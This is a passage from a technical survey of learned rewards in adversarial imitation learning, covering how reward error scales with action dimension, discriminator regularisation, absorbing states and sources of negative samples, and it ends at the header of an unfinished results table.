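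Dimension still affects the amount of data needed to reach a given m. If the tilt comes from fitting a straight line in each dimension to n noisy measurements, the squared error of each slope shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and m² is the sum of d such errors. Reaching the same m in 17 dimensions therefore takes about 17 times as many measurements as in one.

### An irregular error

Suppose the reward error has no pattern. If each of the d action dimensions has k values that the reward network can tell apart, there are N = k^d possible actions. Each action has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The root-mean-square error is σ in any number of dimensions, but an agent that maximises the learned reward seeks out the largest positive errors, and these grow with N.

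A short argument limits how large they get. Let M be the largest of the N errors. For any positive number t,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ N exp(t²σ²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second replaces the exponential of the largest error with the sum of all N exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2, and the choice of t that makes the right side smallest yields

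E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N) = σ√(2d ln k)

For σ = 0.1 and k = 3, the limit is 0.15 in one dimension and 0.61 in 17 dimensions, where there are about 129 million actions. Suppose one action has a true reward of 0.5 and all the others have 0. In one dimension, the agent almost always picks the good action. In 17 dimensions, the largest error among the zero-reward actions is typically about 0.58, so the agent picks one of them roughly three times in four. The root-mean-square error is 0.1 in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the difference.

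This example exaggerates the danger in two ways. A neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar actions, so the errors in those outputs are correlated and the number of independent errors is far smaller than N. Training also improves a policy in small steps, without comparing 129 million actions, so it can miss an isolated peak. Errors in real learned rewards probably combine broad tilts with some local bumps. The tilts are gentler and the bumps fewer when the network's output changes slowly from one action to the next, which is a reason to limit how quickly a learned reward can change across actions.

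### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues at Google tested such limits on ten tasks in a 2021 study of more than 500,000 agents. Five of the tasks use the running and walking bodies, and five use the Adroit hand. The door and hammer tasks each count twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with demonstrations from people.

Experiments that change one setting and fix the rest can mislead, because the best value of one setting often depends on another. Orsini and colleagues therefore gave every agent a random combination of settings. They first varied 57 settings across over 120,000 agents and eliminated clearly poor options, then varied 43 settings across more than 250,000 agents in the main sweep. The table shows the final scores from the main sweep for the tasks with agent-generated demonstrations. A score of 1 equals the expert's return, and a 90th percentile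 of 0.51 means that 90% of the combinations scored 0.51 or less.

| Task | Action numbers | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Ant | 8 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Adroit pen | 24 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Adroit hammer | 26 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.37 |
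| Adroit door | 28 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.04 |

Among the walking and running tasks, scores fall as the number of action dimensions rises. Agents can still match the expert on Humanoid, but with far fewer combinations of settings. The hammer task is an exception, with more action dimensions than Humanoid but a 90th percentile score above the expert's.

### Keeping the discriminator from overfitting

With only about 550 expert pairs, a discriminator can memorise details that have nothing to do with good behaviour and reward the agent for reproducing them. *Regularisation* means changing the training to discourage this. Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers with no regularisation. Four of them matter most here:

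- A gradient penalty discourages steep slopes, as in AMP. This version applies at points between the expert's data and the agent's.
- Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch any input, so the discriminator's output can't change by more than the distance between two inputs.
- Dropout randomly blanks some of the network's inputs and hidden units during training.
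- Weight decay steadily shrinks the network's weights.

Regularisation made a clear difference only on Humanoid and the Adroit tasks, where several methods worked about equally well. Spectral normalisation was the best overall, with the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay slightly behind. Orsini and colleagues had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation before and were surprised by how well they worked. Both needed unusually high settings, with dropout rates of 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units, and weight decay far stronger than in ordinary supervised learning.

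Even spectral normalisation gives a weaker guarantee in high dimensions. Suppose that two inputs differ by 0.1 in every coordinate. The distance between them is 0.37 for Hopper, which has 14 state and action numbers, and about 2.0 for the older Humanoid, which has 393. The discriminator's output may therefore change more than five times as much for Humanoid.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights, complicates the comparison between regularised and unregularised discriminators. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best at a rate of 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. With spectral normalisation, dropout, weight decay or a gradient penalty, the rate mattered much less, and 0.00003 was a good choice. Orsini and colleagues suspect that very slow learning acts as a regulariser. Part of the measured benefit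 of regularisation may therefore come from the unregularised discriminators having learned too fast.

Another result suggests that the learned reward can be wrong near the demonstrations on Humanoid. Adding expert transitions to the data used for policy updates significantly reduced performance there, even with one expert transition for every 256 of the agent's own. On most other tasks, this made little difference. One explanation Orsini and colleagues offer for the lack of benefit is that an overfitted discriminator gives the expert's recorded transitions rewards that are too high.

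Later work supports regularisation, though mostly with weaker evidence. In *Sensor-Space Based Robust Kinematic Control of Redundant Soft Manipulator by Learning* (2025), Meng, Qian and colleagues used GAIL to train a soft, air-driven robot arm with an 18-dimensional state and a 9-dimensional action. Without a gradient penalty, the discriminator's loss settled quickly, but the losses of the policy and of the network that predicts future return became unstable. With the penalty, training was slower and smoother. They did not compare the arm's performance with and without the penalty. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation seemed to improve stability and performance, but does not test for statistical significance. In humanoid control, the push-recovery method of Lee and colleagues still combines a gradient penalty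 with normalised inputs.

In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) penalize both large rewards and changes to the policy. They prove that the gap between agent and expert shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of training episodes and N is the number of expert trajectories. Doubling both therefore halves the guaranteed gap. The guarantee applies to an objective that includes the penalties, so it doesn't directly limit the loss of true return.

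In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Chirra, Teoh and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2021 study. They compared the formulas that turn a discriminator's output into a reward on five simulated bodies, including Ant and Hopper but not Humanoid, and found the same overall trends. They tested the regularisers only on three MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games with a few discrete actions. GAIL's average score on these games was 0.85 with no regulariser, between 0.73 and 0.76 with weight decay, a gradient penalty or an entropy bonus, and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in the 2021 study. They took the settings from Orsini and colleagues, who had chosen them for robot control, so the poor results may partly reflect poor tuning. Still, spectral normalisation isn't a safe default for every task.

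### Input normalisation and human demonstrations

The 348 numbers that describe a humanoid's state have very different scales. Input normalisation subtracts each number's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all of them vary by about the same amount. Orsini and colleagues took these statistics either from the demonstrations, which keeps the scaling fixed, or from everything the agent had encountered, which changes the scaling during training. This choice often mattered more than the reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Normalisation could greatly improve or reduce performance, and the better version depended on the task and, on Ant, also on the regulariser.

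The smooth-error example suggests one reason normalisation can hurt. Suppose a joint angle varies by only 0.001 in the demonstrations. After scaling with the expert's statistics, a deviation of 0.1 by the agent becomes 100, far outside anything in the expert data. The discriminator can then separate agent from expert using this one number, without using the rest of the movement. Orsini and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

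The results also depended on whether the demonstrations came from humans or agents. With human demonstrations on the door and hammer tasks, regularisation helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better. The best regulariser on these tasks was positive-unlabelled training, which allows for some of the agent's behaviour being good. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions improved most results with agent-generated data but worsened them with human data.

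Human demonstrators pause to think, so the most common action in a given posture may be to do nothing. They also stopped recording when they considered the task complete, whereas the agent always had to act for 200 steps. The agent may therefore be unable to match their movements and timing exactly. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this explains why GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), worked best with human data and AIRL's, ln D − ln(1 − D), worked best with agent-generated data. GAIL's reward corresponds to a measure of mismatch that cannot exceed ln 2. The measure behind AIRL's has no upper limit, so a single state that the agent visits but the expert never does can dominate it.

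The door task has 28 action dimensions whether humans or agents demonstrate it, so dimension can't explain the difference in results. At the 95th percentile, the final score corresponds to a true return of about 650 with human demonstrations and 2,620 with agent-generated ones. Much of that gap reflects the demonstrators' own average returns, which were 796 for humans and 2,882 for agents. Orsini and colleagues had human data for only these two tasks, but they conclude that agent-generated demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones for comparing methods.

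### Why staying alive can pay

A learned reward can also be wrong about when an episode should end. The usual code adds no reward after a fall, which is equivalent to giving a reward of 0 at every later step. GAIL's reward formula is never negative, so it favours staying up regardless of what the discriminator has learned. Another common formula, ln D, favours falling because it is never positive.

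Suppose the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere and the discount factor γ is 0.99. GAIL's formula then gives a reward of 0.69 per step. An agent that falls after 50 steps earns a discounted total of about 27, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps earns about 69. If the reward is ln D instead, the totals are about −27 and −69, so the agent scores higher by falling early.

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on Hopper with an untrained discriminator whose output was fixed at 0.5, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The agent still earned a return of about 1,000, around a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus for each step survived, so the agent scored well by staying upright. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has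 learned anything useful.

The same bias is harmful when the expert finishes quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2, and then to the goal. With equal amounts of data from each, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, two thirds for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. GAIL's rewards are then 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the direct route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the detour has a return of 2.44 because it includes the first reward twice.

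They found a similar failure on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. The agent failed completely when trained with 600 human demonstrations and GAIL's original reward.

AIRL's formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training most are negative because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent. The agent can then get a higher total reward by ending the episode early. This bias may help explain GAIL's very low Hopper score in the comparison by Arulkumaran and Lillrank, who gave GAIL this reward formula and made no correction for the end of an episode. It can't be the whole explanation, because their version of AIRL used the same formula and did much better.

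### What absorbing states change

Kostrikov and colleagues removed the assumption that the reward after an episode is 0. When the episode ends, their code sends the agent to an absorbing state, and every later step stays there. One added input is 1 in this state and 0 elsewhere, and all other inputs are 0 in the absorbing state. The code adds the same state to demonstrations that end, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to reach it. The return after the final action a_T then becomes

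r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) / (1 − γ)

Suppose that early in training, D is 0.2 for a clumsy but upright humanoid and, because the expert never falls, only 0.1 for the absorbing state. AIRL's formula turns these into rewards of −1.39 and −2.20 per step. Without the absorbing state, a fall ends the penalties, so the agent does better by falling immediately than by staying up. Adding the absorbing state makes staying up better, because the agent then receives −2.20 at every step after a fall. If the expert does finish its task early, the discriminator can learn a high value for the absorbing state.

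With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations. Five of the ten tasks in Orsini and colleagues' study can end early: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and the pen task. Once absorbing states removed the advantage of always-positive rewards, AIRL's formula performed best on every task with agent-generated demonstrations. GAIL's formula fell behind on Humanoid and the pen task.

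Absorbing states have drawbacks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a task may end in several ways, only some of which count as success. If dropping a cup and placing it on a shelf both lead to the same absorbing state, the reward for that state is the same in both cases. In the paper's experiments, a version with absorbing states also needed more training data than GAIL.

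Another solution is to make all episodes equally long. Chirra and colleagues used 1,000 steps per episode for their simulated bodies, but they didn't fix the length in the MinAtar games because doing so made performance much worse. AIRL's formula did poorly in those games, and they suggest that its mostly negative rewards encouraged the agent to end games early.

How an episode ends affects what an agent learns even when the reward is correct. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained agents on the true reward but let rewards continue after a fall. Each time an agent fell, it lost 10 points and its body returned to the starting position. The agents then fell more often, because riskier movements brought enough extra reward to offset the penalty. A larger penalty reduced falls and sometimes increased the total reward.

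### Is dimension itself the cause?

The tasks in these studies differ in more than dimension. Humanoid has more state and action dimensions than Hopper, but also more ways to fall, more complicated contact with the ground and a different expert. Its lower scores also may not come from reward error. The sweep by Orsini and colleagues included no agents trained on the true reward with the same settings, so it can't show how much of the shortfall would remain with a perfect reward.

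*LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for imitation with whole simulated bodies, compares GAIL with a hand-designed tracking reward on a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, using 12 motion clips and five random seeds. GAIL's median errors were about 1.8 to 2.2 times as large as with the tracking reward, which the paper links to the difficulty of training a discriminator on high-dimensional movement. But the comparison used only one body, and the tracking reward directly rewards staying close to the recorded motion. Both methods also used the same settings file, which may not have suited GAIL.

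Other comparisons suggest that the damage does not simply grow with dimension. Meng and colleagues' soft arm and HalfCheetah have similar combined state and action dimensions, 27 and 23. Training on the arm became unstable without a gradient penalty, whereas training on HalfCheetah gave excellent results without regularisation. The two studies measured different outcomes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

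Wan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how the range of state values affects performance. In Swimmer, a snake-like body can keep turning, so one recorded angle can drift far beyond any value seen earlier in training. They converted every angle to its equivalent within a single full turn, which changed neither the physics nor the number of dimensions. Performance improved by 347% to 1,608% for the three algorithms that had benefited most from random resets. The agents trained on the true reward, so the gains show how much unfamiliar inputs can hurt the policy and value networks. A learned reward network would receive the same inputs.

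Several studies have deliberately added errors to rewards, but they used random noise:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) changed rewards at set rates in two small control tasks and seven Atari games.
- *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) added Gaussian noise to the rewards of simulated robots, replaced some rewards with random values, or removed them at random.
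- *MDP Playground* (2019) varied reward noise together with noise in the physics. Its continuous tasks had two state and two action dimensions by default.

A frozen reward network makes the same error each time an agent visits the same posture, so more experience helps the agent find and exploit that error. Random noise is a poor model of this error because noise averages out. If each reward contained independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average error over 10,000 visits would be about 0.01.

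No published experiment appears to inject a fixed reward error of known size and change only the number of dimensions. No full replication of the 2021 study appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026 either. Researchers could test the effect of dimension by having a single policy control 1, 2, 4 or 8 separate hoppers, with the average of their rewards as the true reward. Each hopper would move and fall as it does alone, so the dimension would increase without changing the underlying task. The researchers could then add either a smooth or an irregular error, keep its root-mean-square size on the training data fixed, and measure whether regret grows with the number of hoppers.

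## Why does a reward learned from successes need negative samples?

Suppose a reward network is trained only to output 1 for every state and action in a set of expert demonstrations. A network that outputs 1 everywhere has zero training error, but it gives every policy the same reward. A network that outputs 1 on the demonstrations and 3 everywhere else also has zero training error, and an agent trained on it gets the most reward by avoiding everything the expert did. More demonstrations don't rule out either network, because they contain only successes.

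Real networks usually extrapolate smoothly, which can be just as harmful. Suppose the demonstrations only include forward leans between 0.1 and 0.2 radians, and the humanoid's learned reward rises from 0.8 to 0.9 over that range. If the network continues this trend, the reward is 1.7 at a lean of 1 radian (57 degrees), where the humanoid is falling. The agent's coverage ratio is infinite there, so accuracy on the demonstrations doesn't limit regret.

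More flexible networks don't solve this. According to *FM-IRL* (2025), a discriminator built on an expressive generative model can easily overfit the expert data and give misleading rewards in unseen states. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may reach such states and exploit spurious correlations in the reward.

A negative sample supplies some of the missing information. If the training data also include a lean of 0.5 radians with a target reward of 0.2, a constant output no longer fits, and the learned reward has to decrease somewhere between leans of 0.2 and 0.5 radians. But the new sample doesn't determine the reward at 1 radian. Beyond 0.5 radians, the network's output could keep falling or rise again, and both would fit the data equally well.

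### Can expert data be enough?

Some methods use no negative samples. *From Novelty to Imitation* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) uses a frozen network whose random weights turn each state transition into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers on expert transitions. The mismatch between the two networks starts out large and shrinks on the expert's transitions, so the negative squared mismatch can serve as a reward. On the D4RL tasks, agents trained offline on this reward performed competitively with methods that use the true reward.

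However, nothing in the training keeps the mismatch large on non-expert transitions. Chaudhary and Behera offer a theorem that the average mismatch is higher on a broad dataset than on expert data, but they assume that it is higher on some set of non-expert transitions. Even that assumption doesn't guarantee the result. Suppose the mismatch is 1 on expert transitions, 2 on a tenth of the non-expert ones and 0 on the rest. The assumption holds, yet the average over non-expert transitions is only 0.2, and nine tenths of the non-expert transitions receive a higher reward than the expert ones.

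Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2025), in *Noise-Guided Transport*, compared this kind of reward with and without negative samples. Write h for the mismatch between the two networks. Their method minimises

E_expert[h] − E_agent[h]

and uses exp(−h) as the reward. The second term raises the mismatch on the agent's own behaviour, and dropping it leaves a reward trained only on expert data. They trained agents on simulated bodies with 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations and four random seeds. The full method matched the expert on every task. On Humanoid, they report that only one of the other methods made any progress, and it was a diffusion-based method, not the expert-only version. The comparison supports using negative samples, but the agent's data also keep the reward changing during training, which may account for part of the improvement.

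### Lowering the value of nearby states

An offline method can create negative samples by adding noise to the demonstrations. In *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, Luo, Xu and Ma (2019) did this for a *value function*, which predicts the return from each state. They used a known reward of −1 per step until the robot reached its goal.

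Demonstrations don't determine the expert's value function in states the expert never visits, because the expert could behave in any way there without changing the data. Luo and colleagues fill this gap with a simple rule. If a state is close to a demonstrated one but absent from the data, its value should be lower, since the expert would otherwise probably have gone through it. For a demonstrated state s and a noisy copy s̃, they add the loss

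( V(s) − λ‖s − s̃‖ − V(s̃) )²

where λ sets how fast the value falls with distance. Ideally, s would be the closest expert state to s̃, and having many dimensions helps. If the expert's states lie along a curve in a 17-dimensional space, on average only 1/17 of the noise's squared length points along the curve. The rest points away from it, so s is close to the nearest expert state.

To choose an action, the agent starts from the cloned policy's action and considers random variations of it. A learned model of the physics predicts the next state for each variation, and the agent picks the one whose predicted state has the highest value. Since values decrease with distance from the demonstrations, this tends to steer the robot back towards them.

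Luo and colleagues prove that the robot stays close if λ is large enough. Suppose it is within a distance ε of the expert's states, and some available action would bring it within cε, where c is less than 1. The agent might choose another action that leaves the robot at distance D. It does so only if other differences in value, including errors in the networks, make up for the larger distance penalty. If those differences total at most κ, then

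λD ≤ λcε + κ

so D is at most ε whenever λ ≥ κ/((1 − c)ε). The same argument applies at every later step. It requires a corrective action to exist, which excludes cases such as a robot that has fallen off a cliff.

The experiments tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to pick up or push a block. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | No negative samples | With negative samples |
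|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Pick and place | 200 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 84.0 |
| Push | 100 | 37.3 | 29.3 | 44.0 |
| Push | 200 | 51.3 | 38.7 | 55.2 |

Without negative samples, following the value function did worse than copying the expert. Adding them raised success by 12 to 27 points, enough to beat copying in all four cases. These tests involved few dimensions, because the value function used only the positions of the arm and the block, plus the gripper in the picking task.

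### How SR-Reward lowers rewards near the demonstrations

Azad and colleagues apply the same idea directly to a learned reward. SR-Reward's other losses use only the expert's data, so on their own they leave the reward unconstrained elsewhere. For each expert state s and action a in a batch, the training code does the following:

1. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every number in the state and action, which gives s̃ and ã.
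2. It encodes both states and measures the distance between the feature vectors φ(s, a) and φ(s̃, ã), which include the actions.
3. It computes a decay factor, α = exp(−distance/σ²), where σ is a setting that controls how quickly the reward falls.
4. It adds the loss ( r(s̃, ã) − α r(s, a) )², which pushes the noisy pair's reward towards α times the expert's.

If the expert's reward is 0.8 and α is 0.84, the target for the noisy copy is 0.67. Azad and colleagues describe the decay as Gaussian, but the formula doesn't square the distance, so the reward falls steeply as soon as the agent leaves the expert's data. With σ = 1, a distance of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.90, compared with 0.99 if the distance were squared.

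The published pseudocode also adds the negative samples to the batch the policy trains on. Each one has its own learned reward but keeps the expert's next state. The policy therefore trains on some transitions that never happened. For example, a humanoid that leans too far and pushes the wrong way still ends up where the expert did. This approximation is reasonable for small noise but not for large noise.

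Luo and colleagues advise against penalising unfamiliar actions. An agent that has drifted off course may need an action the expert never took, and a penalty could discourage it from recovering. This concern applies to SR-Reward, which perturbs actions as well as states. However, its penalty affects the immediate reward, and a higher future return can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the learned reward is 1 per step on the expert's path, 0.8 per step beside it, and 0.6 for a corrective action. At γ = 0.99, correcting once and then staying on the path gives a return of 0.6 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.6, while staying beside it forever gives 80. Recovery is the better choice if the agent estimates these returns correctly.

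### The penalty depends on dimension

Suppose the noise changes only the action, which has d dimensions. The squared distance averages dβ², so the typical distance is β√d. With β = 0.1 and σ = 1, that is 0.17 for Hopper's 3 action dimensions and 0.49 for the 24 dimensions of the Adroit pen task. The decay factors are

exp(−0.17) = 0.84 and exp(−0.49) = 0.61

The same noise in each joint therefore lowers the target reward by 16% in one task and 39% in the other. To limit the reduction to 16% in 24 dimensions, β would have to fall to about 0.035 or σ rise to about 1.7.

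Higher dimension also leaves more of the action space without samples. In 24 dimensions, about 95% of the noisy actions lie between 0.35 and 0.63 from the original, with few closer or farther away. If each action number can range from −1 to 1, a ball holding 95% of the samples around one expert action fills about 1% of the action space in 3 dimensions, but less than one part in a quadrillion in 24. The reward in the rest of the space still depends on how the network extrapolates.

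Azad and colleagues used different settings for different groups of tasks. The table gives the resulting decay factors at the typical distance, again with noise only in the action.

| Task | Action numbers | β | σ | Decay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 8 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| Adroit pen | 24 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| Adroit door | 28 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.003 |

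The hand tasks get much less noise but a far stronger penalty. A typical noisy action keeps most of the expert's reward on Hopper and almost none of it on the door task. Adding noise to the state as well changes little on Hopper. Because the encoder normalises its outputs, two encoded states can't be more than √2 apart, so the distance between them can't lower Hopper's factor below 0.78.

Dimension explains only part of the difference between tasks. Azad and colleagues recommend setting β near the median standard deviation of the numbers in the demonstrations, and σ between 3 and 7 times β. If σ = 3β, the exponent's size is

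β√d / (3β)² = √d / (9β)

so making the noise ten times smaller makes the exponent ten times larger. This happens because the formula divides a distance by σ² instead of σ. Dividing by σ√d would keep the typical factor the same at every noise level and in every dimension.

The paper's settings for ManiSkill2, β = 0.03 and σ = 0.3, fall outside the recommended range because σ is 10 times β. For an arm with seven action dimensions, these settings give a factor of 0.41. If σ were 3 times β, the factor would be about 0.00006, so almost any deviation would lose the whole reward.

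They also trained agents on StackCube with a grid of β and σ values. Large values of either tended to reduce performance. They attribute this to very noisy samples being too far from the demonstrations to be useful, and to a large σ giving expert and noisy behaviour nearly the same reward.

### Tests with and without negative samples

Azad and colleagues first trained the reward on ten demonstrations in a two-dimensional maze, where the expert moves counter-clockwise from near the bottom right to a goal near the centre. They computed the reward for moving up, down, left and right at every point on a grid. Without negative samples, the reward was often too high in places the expert never visited. Adding negative samples greatly reduced these errors, and the reward still favoured the expert's direction of travel. For instance, moving left earned more in the upper part of the path, where the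 expert had moved left.

A second test used the Adroit relocate task, in which a hand moves a ball to a target. It measured the return under the learned reward for expert trajectories with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise added. When the reward was trained without negative samples, the return fell only modestly, even with substantial noise. With negative samples, the return dropped at a noise level of 0.1 and then fell much more steeply.

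This shows that the training changed the reward as intended, but the test used the same kind of noise as the training, and a policy's mistakes look different. For example, a hand that repeatedly closes just beside the ball follows a smooth, physically possible trajectory that may look nothing like an expert trajectory with random noise.

The remaining tests measured the agents' performance on ManiSkill2. On all three tasks, SparseQL did about as well with negative samples as without them, or better, and the benefit was larger on StackCube and TurnFaucet than on the easier PickCube. Azad and colleagues also replaced the exponential decay with Luo and colleagues' linear decay, applying it to the reward instead of the value function. The exponential version performed better, especially on StackCube. But the full method's StackCube scores varied widely between seeds. If the linear version's scores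 did too, the two five-seed averages could easily differ by 10 points by chance.

The two decay rules differ most at large distances. If the expert reward, λ and σ are all 1, the linear target at a distance of 0.49 is 0.51 and the exponential target is 0.61. At a distance of 2, the linear target is −1 and the exponential target is 0.14. SR-Reward can't be negative, so the network couldn't output −1. This may have put the linear rule at a disadvantage, depending on the value of λ.

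The reason negative samples helped SparseQL is also unclear. SparseQL learns only from actions in its training data, so an inflated reward for some other action can't directly lead it to choose that action. The added samples could instead have helped by giving the policy more varied states and actions to train on. Azad and colleagues didn't test the change to the reward separately from the change to the policy's training data, so the ablations are only weak evidence that lower rewards away from the demonstrations caused the improvement.

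### Far from the demonstrations

Azad and colleagues acknowledge that their negative samples don't prevent inflated rewards far from the expert's behaviour. They consider SR-Reward better suited to offline training, where the policy has little opportunity to explore. Luo and colleagues also constrain only nearby states, which they prove is enough when the robot starts on the expert's path and never moves more than ε away. An online agent that starts with random actions can leave that region within a few steps. Larger noise would place samples further from the expert, as it does in NEAR, but with a single noise level, fewer samples would remain close.

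Azad and colleagues tested the online case on HalfCheetah. They trained SR-Reward on the demonstrations, then trained an agent on that reward for a million steps using TD3, a standard online algorithm. The agent did notably worse than one trained on the true reward, and negative samples only partly improved the reward's robustness. Offline, the two rewards had produced nearly equal scores on this task. HalfCheetah has only 6 action dimensions and its episodes don't end when the body falls, so high dimension and early endings are unlikely to explain the online result.

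## Where should negative samples come from, and when do they mislead?

A useful negative sample has to be bad and resemble something the agent will do. SR-Reward's noisy copies of demonstrations rarely resemble an online agent's mistakes. The agent's own attempts are always realistic, but fewer of them are bad as training goes on. Edited expert videos are easy to make but imitate only some kinds of failure, while recordings of real failures are hard to collect.

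| Source of negative samples | What the reward can learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own attempts | which behaviour the agent shows more often than the expert | some of the attempts are good |
| Expert videos played backwards | that undoing progress is bad | some tasks require moving back |
| Expert videos with the wrong instruction | that success depends on the task | no examples of clumsy or unsafe movement |
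| Recorded robot failures | what real mistakes look like | high cost, and a new policy may fail differently |

### Playing expert videos backwards

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network on pairs of frames from expert videos. For frames number u and v in a video of T frames, the network learns to predict

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

The target is positive if the second frame comes later and negative if it comes earlier. In a video of 101 frames, the target is 0.01 for one step forward and −0.01 for one step back. The reversed pairs act as negative samples, because a robot that moves from a late frame to an early one has undone some of its work. During training, the agent's reward for each step is the predicted distance between its current frame and its next one.

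Liu and colleagues tested the reward on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 100 expert videos per task and eight random seeds. After 200,000 steps, the agents succeeded almost every time on nine tasks. They also outperformed agents trained on the benchmark's hand-designed reward on nine tasks. But the agents received a bonus whenever the simulator registered success, so these scores don't measure the learned reward alone.

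Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of negative samples by training the network only on forward pairs. Success fell sharply on two tasks, pushing a kettle with a stick and dropping a ball into a basket. Failed grasps are common in both, and without reversed pairs the learned reward scored them as partial success.

Reversed pairs can mislead when a task requires the robot to retrace a movement. Suppose a video with frames numbered 0 to 5 shows a robot opening a drawer, putting an object inside and withdrawing its hand. Frames 1 and 4 look identical because the hand is in the same place. Withdrawing from frame 3 to frame 4 is correct and counts as one step forward, but the same two images also appear in the training data as frames 3 and 1, which counts as two steps back. If both labels occur equally often, the network predicts their average, half a step back, and penalises the correct movement.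 TimeRewarder samples short intervals more often, which reduces the penalty here to about 0.15 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several past frames so that it can tell the two moments apart.

### Rewound videos and wrong instructions

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward network that takes a written instruction and all video frames up to the current one. The network predicts progress, a number that rises from 0 to 1 over a successful demonstration. To imitate a failure, the training code plays a demonstration up to a random frame and then runs it backwards for a random number of frames. Rewinding a video of a robot grasping a cup, for example, makes it look as if the robot grasps the cup and then drops it. If a 100-frame video turns back at frame 60 and rewinds for 20 frames, the target progress rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40.

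The code also pairs instructions with unrelated videos and sets the target for these pairs to 0. Zhang and colleagues chose synthetic failures because recording real ones burdens the demonstrators, whereas rewinding works on any existing dataset. They used about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data.

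Zhang and colleagues report that ReWiND beat other methods by a factor of two in simulation and improved the pretrained policies of a real two-armed robot by a factor of five. As with TimeRewarder, the agent received a success bonus in addition to the learned reward, and a human supervisor judged whether each attempt succeeded. The bonus matters more for ReWiND because its reward at each step is the level of progress instead of the change in progress. A robot that holds a cup just short of the shelf may keep earning about 0.9 per step, while under TimeRewarder it would earn about zero.

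Many failures don't look like a success in reverse. If a robot pours nuts onto a plate, the rewound video shows the nuts flying back into the cup. Zhang and colleagues argue that such impossible sequences are harmless because no agent will produce them. But they also contain no information about the real failure, where the nuts land on the table.

### How good behaviour ends up labelled as bad

Adversarial methods such as GAIL avoid unrealistic failures by using the agent's own attempts as negative samples. Early in training, almost all of these attempts are bad. Later the agent begins to succeed, but the discriminator is still trained to give low values to these successes, which are *false negatives*.

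With unlimited data, false negatives lower the reward for success, but success still earns more than failure. If the expert always succeeds and the discriminator's only input is the outcome, GAIL's reward for success falls towards 0.69 as the agent improves, while failure still earns 0.

A discriminator trained on few demonstrations can overfit to irrelevant details and, as a result, give successful attempts rewards as low as those for failures.

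*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in BabyAI, a two-dimensional gridworld in which an agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and follows written instructions. In GoToLocal, the agent must reach a named object. In PickupLoc, the instruction also describes where the object is. In PutNextLocal, the agent must put one object next to another. The discriminator judged whole episodes, and the agent received its reward only at the end of each episode.

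One experiment measured the damage from successful attempts among the negative samples by using the environment's true reward to remove them all. The agent never received the true reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds. For each task, the larger dataset has as many demonstrations as behavioural cloning needs to exceed 99% success, and the smaller one has 1/64 as many.

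| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL, successes removed | Żołna and colleagues' remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
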